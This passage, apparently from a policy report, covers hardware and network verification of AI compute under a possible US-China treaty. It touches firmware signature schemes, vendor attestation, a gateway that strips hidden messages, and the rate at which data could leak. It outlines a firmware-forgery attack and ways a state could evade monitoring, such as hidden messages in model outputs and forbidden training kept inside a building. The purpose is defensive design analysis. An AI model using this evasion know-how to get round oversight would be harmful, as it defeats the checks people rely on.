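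The security objection is weak against a location check, which doesn't need the power to switch anything off. It is much stronger against an enforcement device, because anyone who took control of the device could disable a country's accelerators. Guarantee modules would carry the same risk if they could block an accelerator's data, so the objection supports separating verification from enforcement more than it supports choosing one placement over the other.

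Ansari gives another reason to act soon. Governments can impose hardware requirements today because few companies make advanced chips, but Ansari expects production to become less concentrated in roughly the time the hardware would take to develop. If production spread to more countries, both built-in features and modules fitted at the factory would become harder to require.

### Replacing outdated cryptography

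Security hardware needs a way to replace its cryptography, because someone may find a weakness in that cryptography while the hardware is still in use. If a vendor began a design in 2027, took four years to bring it to market, and sold chips that lasted five years, the chips would still be in use in 2036, about a decade after the designers chose their signature scheme.

Firmware updates can replace most of the cryptography in either placement. New firmware could sign attestation reports with a different scheme, or use one to check licenses. The difficulty is the permanent code that starts the chip and checks the signature on the firmware itself. Suppose that code supports only one signature scheme, and someone learns to forge signatures in it. The attack could work as follows:

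1. The vendor releases firmware that uses a new, safe scheme for everything it signs or checks.
2. The permanent code still uses the old scheme to decide whether to accept firmware.
3. The prover writes its own firmware, gives it a higher version number, and forges the vendor's signature.
4. The chip accepts the forgery, and rollback protection doesn't help because the version number is higher.

The prover's firmware could then produce false reports, and could sign them with the new scheme if it had access to the necessary key. No update could reliably fix this, because the permanent code would accept later forgeries too.

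Designers can prepare by including two unrelated signature schemes in the permanent code and requiring a valid signature from each. They could also include a fuse that retires one scheme and leaves the other active. The vendor has to add these features before manufacturing the chip. An accelerator without them would need a new die, which in practice means a new accelerator. On boards where a separate controller checks the firmware first, a new controller might add another check, but an attacker with physical access could try to bypass it.

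The embedded off-switches would be especially hard to change. According to Ansari, each block checks licenses with compact circuits for the ECDSA signature scheme and stores its public keys in permanent memory. If someone broke that scheme, they could forge licenses to keep the chips running indefinitely.

A guarantee module would have permanent boot code too, so being separate doesn't make its root of trust easier to update. But the parties could replace the module and keep the accelerator, whereas nobody can practically swap a security chiplet after the package leaves the factory. If the module used an FPGA, the parties could also change many of its circuits without replacing it, although the fixed circuits that load the configuration might depend on an older scheme.

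Replacing modules would still be slow. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs in trays of four has 25,000 trays. If inspectors could supervise 50 replacements a day, the work would take 500 days, and the prover would have a legitimate reason to open every enclosure. Until a tray's module was replaced, the verifier would need other evidence from that tray. A plug-in module outside the main enclosure would be quicker to replace, but also easier for an attacker to remove.

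A new module wouldn't fix a weakness in the accelerator's keys. If the module identifies its accelerator by checking a signature, and the accelerator can't change its signature scheme, a prover might substitute a decoy that forges the replies. An interlock would be less vulnerable to this than a module that relies on the accelerator's signed reports, because the interlock observes the data directly.

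Petrie and Aarne would prefer guarantee processors to use cryptography that resists quantum computers, and designers starting now could follow the US standards for it. A Chinese verifier might suspect that an American standard contains a hidden weakness, so the parties could require signatures in two schemes, one chosen by each side, so that a forger would have to break both.

Using two schemes would also help if one party learned of a weakness before the others did. With only one scheme, a government that knew of the weakness could forge firmware or reports while the other parties still relied on that scheme.

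Old usage receipts also need protection, because anyone who can forge a module's or an accelerator's signatures can create false receipts with earlier dates. A verifier that had stored the original receipts on arrival could compare them with any presented later. Otherwise, the parties would need to re-sign the archive with a new scheme before anyone could exploit the weakness in the old one.

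## Fleets that mix American and Chinese chips

A treaty between the United States and China would cover accelerators from Nvidia, AMD and Google and from Huawei, Hygon and other Chinese makers. Chinese companies own chips from both countries. One verification scheme could probably cover them all, but the closer its checks are to the accelerator, the more of it engineers would have to redo for each vendor.

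### What Huawei and Hygon disclose

Huawei's accelerators, the Ascend series of neural processing units (NPUs), appear to have many of the same security features as Nvidia's. According to a Huawei white paper (2025), each NPU has a built-in root of trust that supports secure boot and DICE, a standard way for a chip to derive keys from a secret and from hashes of its firmware. The NPU can also prove its identity and what software it runs to a remote verifier. Huawei says its boot firmware has passed evaluation at level 4 or above under Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products.

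Nvidia's system requires a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, which the TEE.fail attack exploited. Huawei instead protects the NPU itself, so the host's operating system and drivers can't read the models and data in its private memory. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype on the older Ascend 910A that uses an on-chip security module as its root of trust and has low overhead. If production chips work this way, a forged CPU report would do less damage. But Huawei also offers a platform that joins the NPU's protected area to one on its Kunpeng CPUs, and its users would again depend on the security of both chips.

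For clusters, Huawei describes a system called Unisec, in which only chips that have passed a software check can join a trusted group. The group shares a master key and derives separate data keys from it for each session. Unisec resembles the encrypted cluster that Petrie and Aarne proposed, but Huawei's own equipment would control the keys. A treaty would need a signed running total of the chip's work, which none of these features provides.

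These are mostly Huawei's own claims, and the ASCEND-CC team also included Huawei researchers.

Huawei's *Trusted Computing 3.0* describes another root of trust, in the management controller of Kunpeng servers. It follows a Chinese industry framework of the same name. The controller starts before the CPU and checks the first software the CPU will run. For this purpose, most Western servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which records measurements but doesn't act on them. Huawei's controller can stop processes, disable CPU cores or restart the server. Petrie and Aarne considered a similar position for a guarantee processor, but a foreign owner would want to know who writes the rules for such a powerful component.

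Hygon makes CPUs and also accelerators that it calls DCUs. It says both support confidential and trusted computing, according to GMT8 Press' *HaiGuang Information releases the annual version of DCU software stack* (2026). This does not establish whether the DCU has its own protected key or relies on the CPU's. A verifier would need to know this for Hygon and for Cambricon, Moore Threads and every other maker whose chips the treaty covered.

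### Links, boards and cryptography

Huawei connects its NPUs with a link called UnifiedBus and opened the version 2.0 specification in September 2025. This should make an interlock easier to design for UnifiedBus than for Nvidia's proprietary NVLink. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* reports that the link is meant to join more than 10,000 NPUs in one unit. Zhang's *华为全联接大会*, a Chinese press report on the same conference, gives the sizes of two planned units, the Atlas 950 with 8,192 accelerators and the Atlas 960 with 15,488.

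Units of this size are far too large for an enclosure that contains all the links, as a rack-sized one does for an NVL72. Modules around smaller groups would have to guard the UnifiedBus links. Forrester lists 2 terabytes per second for each Ascend 950PR, so by Petrie and Aarne's formula encryption would take

2 × 10¹² × 75 = 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

That is 15 percent of the chip's own eight-bit computing power, compared with 3.4 percent for NVLink on an H100.

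Board formats differ too. Nvidia has its NVL72 boards, AMD has sold several accelerators in an open module format called OAM, and Google designs its own trays for TPUs. A close-fitting enclosure would need a separate version for each format.

China also has its own cryptographic standards, mainly SM2 for signatures, SM3 for fingerprints and SM4 for encryption, where American products typically use ECDSA, SHA-2 and AES. A verification program can support both sets, but hardware is less flexible, because permanent boot code may accept only one signature scheme and a circuit built for AES can't run SM4. *HI-SM4* (Chen, Dong and Wang, 2026) describes a program that runs SM4 on Hygon's accelerators, but such a program takes computing power away from AI work.

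American and Chinese concepts of confidential computing are more alike than the two countries' algorithms. *机密计算平台技术要求与测评方法* (2025), a Chinese industry standard for testing confidential computing platforms, takes its definition of confidential computing from a national framework, and that definition would be familiar to any American vendor. But the standard refers to a Chinese specification for testing random numbers, so a module meant for both countries might have to pass two sets of tests.

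### The H20 dispute

China has already objected to security features it suspected in an American accelerator. Fortune (2025) reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, over concerns that its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. The regulator's statement, quoted by TRT World, mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature.

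Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law. This summons required Nvidia to explain the alleged risks and submit supporting documents.

The statement cited the American experts rather than a technical examination of an H20, so it is weak evidence that the chip contains a backdoor. It is better evidence of how Chinese officials might react to a verification feature on an American die. Some American lawmakers and treaty designers want location checks and remote shutdown. Nvidia would also struggle to prove that a feature was absent, because no single inspection method can rule out hidden circuits.

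### Recognizing each other's attestation

The parties could avoid new hardware by accepting each vendor's existing attestation. Verification software would translate the vendors' reports into a common format, and each state would accept a list of the other's root certificates and approved firmware. CNCF (2025), a foundation for open-source cloud software, notes that attestation on Intel and AMD processors depends on the vendor's root of trust, and asks whether customers could become partly independent of it. Nvidia's GPUs also depend on the vendor's root of trust, as do Ascend chips, according to Huawei's description.

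How much a signature is worth depends on who made the chip and who operates it.

| Accelerator | Verifier | Value of the vendor's attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD or Google chip in the United States | China | Low, because the vendor is subject to the prover's government |
| Huawei or Hygon chip in China | United States | Low, for the same reason |
| Nvidia chip in China | United States | Higher, but the Chinese owner may suspect tracking or shutdown |
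| Huawei chip in the United States | China | Higher, but the American owner may have the same suspicion |

Mutual recognition therefore works best for chips that one side made and the other runs. The H20 dispute concerned such chips. Their share of China's fleet will shrink if American export rules tighten and Huawei releases new accelerators through 2028 as planned.

Huawei plans to spread the root of trust for its cloud over several devices, so that a security failure in some of them doesn't compromise the whole cluster. This would reassure a foreign verifier only if someone other than Huawei made some of those devices.

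### One module for every accelerator

A common guarantee module would treat every accelerator as a black box and would ideally have an interlock on the accelerator's data path. The guarantee processor, its keys, the treaty rules and the log of operations could be the same for every vendor.

Some parts of the design would have to be adapted to each vendor's chips. The module needs a connection for each vendor's links, and its enclosure has to fit each board and cooling system. Rahman and Tajdari trained their workload classifier only on Nvidia GPUs, so developers would need to record new runs on Ascend and Hygon hardware before relying on a version for those chips. Checks that recompute a sample of results would also have to allow for how each accelerator rounds numbers.

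A common module has a political advantage because both states would examine the same device and use it around their own accelerators. A state that planted an ordinary flaw in the design would expose its own data centers to anyone who found the flaw. But that risk doesn't deter a state from planting a flaw that only it can exploit, such as the one people suspected in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

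### Monitoring the network boundary

Monitoring at the edge of the data center avoids most of the differences between vendors, because data usually leaves over standard optical Ethernet whatever accelerators are inside. Cankaya and colleagues designed their taps for this position, as part of a Secure Gateway Device that needs no jointly trusted processor. Outgoing data would pass through it roughly as follows:

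1. In advance, the prover and verifier each choose random numbers and commit to them before seeing the other's. They then reveal and combine them, so neither controls the result. This is the digital equivalent of a fair coin flip.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could hide a message. Where a field has to be unpredictable, it uses the shared random numbers.
3. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't easily carry a message.
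4. It computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the contents and sends only the hash to the verifier.
5. A passive optical splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. Other splitters let each side check that the other's equipment used the agreed numbers and left the hashes unaltered.
6. The prover stores the original data, in case the verifier asks a secure facility to rerun the work behind a particular hash.

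Nobody has built a demonstration device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect one to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They note that other researchers have already built equipment that rewrites packet headers at 100 gigabits per second.

Differences between accelerators matter again when the facility reruns the work, because results match to the last digit only if the hardware, software and grouping of requests are all the same. The facility would therefore need both Ascend and Nvidia chips, so that it could rerun each piece of work on the kind of chip that first ran it. It would not have to trust these chips if taps controlled the information that left them. Alternatively, it could use software that imitates each chip's arithmetic. Researchers have published such models for Nvidia's matrix circuits, and each Chinese accelerator would need an equivalent.

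Vendor encryption could also interfere with the gateway. Huawei's PHYSec encrypts the entire bit stream on an optical link, including packet headers, and hides the packets' length and frequency. It adds only about 20 nanoseconds of delay at 400 gigabits per second, so operators have little reason to avoid it. The gateway must read headers to rewrite them, so the prover would have to remove this encryption before the data reached the gateway.

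### How much could leak out

The largest leak that Cankaya and colleagues identify is the one in the AI models' answers. Because the verifier has to tolerate rounding differences in a rerun, a prover could choose among the acceptable answers to spell out a hidden message, at about 0.1 bits per token. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, the total is

0.1 × 2,000 × 200,000 = 4 × 10⁷ bits per second,

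or 40 megabits per second. This is a worst case in which the whole cluster serves customers at full capacity and the prover controls every answer. Software that produces identical results each time could remove most of the leak. Cankaya and colleagues cite a version that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released for a leading model, reportedly with little loss of speed.

Data might also leave without using the monitored cables, for instance as radio signals, as sound, or over the power supply. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), by the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, examines whether a verifier could block these paths in an existing building. MIRI is an AI safety research institute in California. The study is based on a three-week literature survey. Its target is to limit leaks to a few kilobits per second, because stopping them completely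 would cost far more.

| Path | Estimated rate | Time to move one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers, worst case | 40 megabits per second | 2.3 days |
| Physical side channels, if MIRI's defenses work | 5 kilobits per second | About 50 years |
| Pretended hardware failures | 1 kilobit per day | About 20 million years |

The leak through model answers is about 8,000 times as large as MIRI would tolerate. Expensive physical defenses would therefore add little protection against the theft of a whole model until someone fixed that leak.

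In the MIRI Technical Governance Team's example, a sheet-metal enclosure surrounds eight Nvidia NVL72 racks and is fitted with jammers, radio sensors, power filters and vibration isolation. The parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks. At that rate, parts for 100,000 GPUs would cost $6 million to $26 million.

This figure, below 1 percent of the cluster's cost, leaves out several large expenses, including guards and inspectors. Taking apart ten racks to look for hidden transmitters could destroy $40 million of hardware, more than the cost of all the parts. A sample of ten has a 95 percent chance of including an altered rack only if about a quarter of the racks are altered. If the verifier also wanted to remove messages hidden in the light by converting the optical signals between groups of racks during training, the transceivers could add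 several percent to the cost of the servers. MIRI's team recommends that the parties build a prototype and try to defeat it before relying on the design.

### Work that never leaves the building

Even a perfect gateway would not monitor the computing inside the data center. A prover could train a forbidden model and use it there, for example to do research whose results are short. At 5 kilobits per second, sending out a 100-kilobyte technical report would take less than three minutes. The design also doesn't limit data hidden in incoming traffic, so a prover could bring in a forbidden model disguised as customers' requests.

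A larger boundary can hide more work. According to Zhang, one Atlas 950 unit will perform about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. In a year at full speed, it could perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than the 10²⁶ limit that Petrie and Aarne use as an example.

A guarantee module could observe such a run as it happened, using signals such as memory contents and power use. An on-die block could do the same if the vendor gave it access to these signals and a way to report them. Either could also stop the accelerators. The gateway could at most cut off the building's connections, and the chips inside would keep working.

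Cankaya and colleagues are designing taps for the links inside the data center, which would capture some of the data accelerators exchange during training. But a single Ascend 950PR can exchange data 160 times as fast as a typical 100-gigabit link at the building's edge. The taps would also have to work with NVLink, UnifiedBus and every other type of internal link, so monitoring would no longer be independent of the vendor.

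| | Each vendor's attestation | Common module | Network boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can check | Firmware and settings | The work of each accelerator | Data entering and leaving the building |
| Whom the verifier must trust | Each vendor | The module's makers, unless audits are good enough | Guards and inspectors, who must ensure there is no other way out |
| What changes with the vendor | Keys, report formats and approved firmware | Link connections, enclosures and some checks | Chips or software for rerunning work |
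| Stage of development | In commercial use | Mostly paper designs | A design with a partial simulation |

The boundary gateway looks like the easiest of these to share across a mixed fleet, but it reveals the least about training.

### Prospects for joint work

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025), an Oxford report, finds that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. Some of these agreements would need only existing hardware, and others would need major investment in new equipment.

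Chinese and Western researchers have since begun to study the subject together. The paper by Shih and colleagues, published on November 24, 2026, discusses how to turn the goals of AI governance into specific, checkable claims. It describes three complementary ways to check them, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and considers how the United States and China could develop verification technology that both trust. Shih and colleagues stress that some of the mechanisms are more mature than others, and that acceptable arrangements will require more research, testing, and discussions with governments and companies.

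In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on a Tsinghua University website, Dong argues for tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and says developers need not be the only ones to hold them. This is close to the purpose of a guarantee module, but the proposal comes from an individual commentator, not the Chinese government.

Official talks are at an earlier stage. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the planned incident channel is meant for threats to national security. By early November the two governments had held what Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* calls their first government-to-government dialogue on AI, and had made the talks a formal bilateral mechanism. A notification system relies on each government to report its own incidents, while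 chip verification would require both to let in the other's equipment or inspectors.

A joint technical test could be much smaller. Cankaya and colleagues suggest starting with one inference server, one gateway and one verification server. Adding an Ascend server to a setup with an Nvidia one would show whether the same gateway works for both, and how closely a rerun on one vendor's chips can match work done on the other's.
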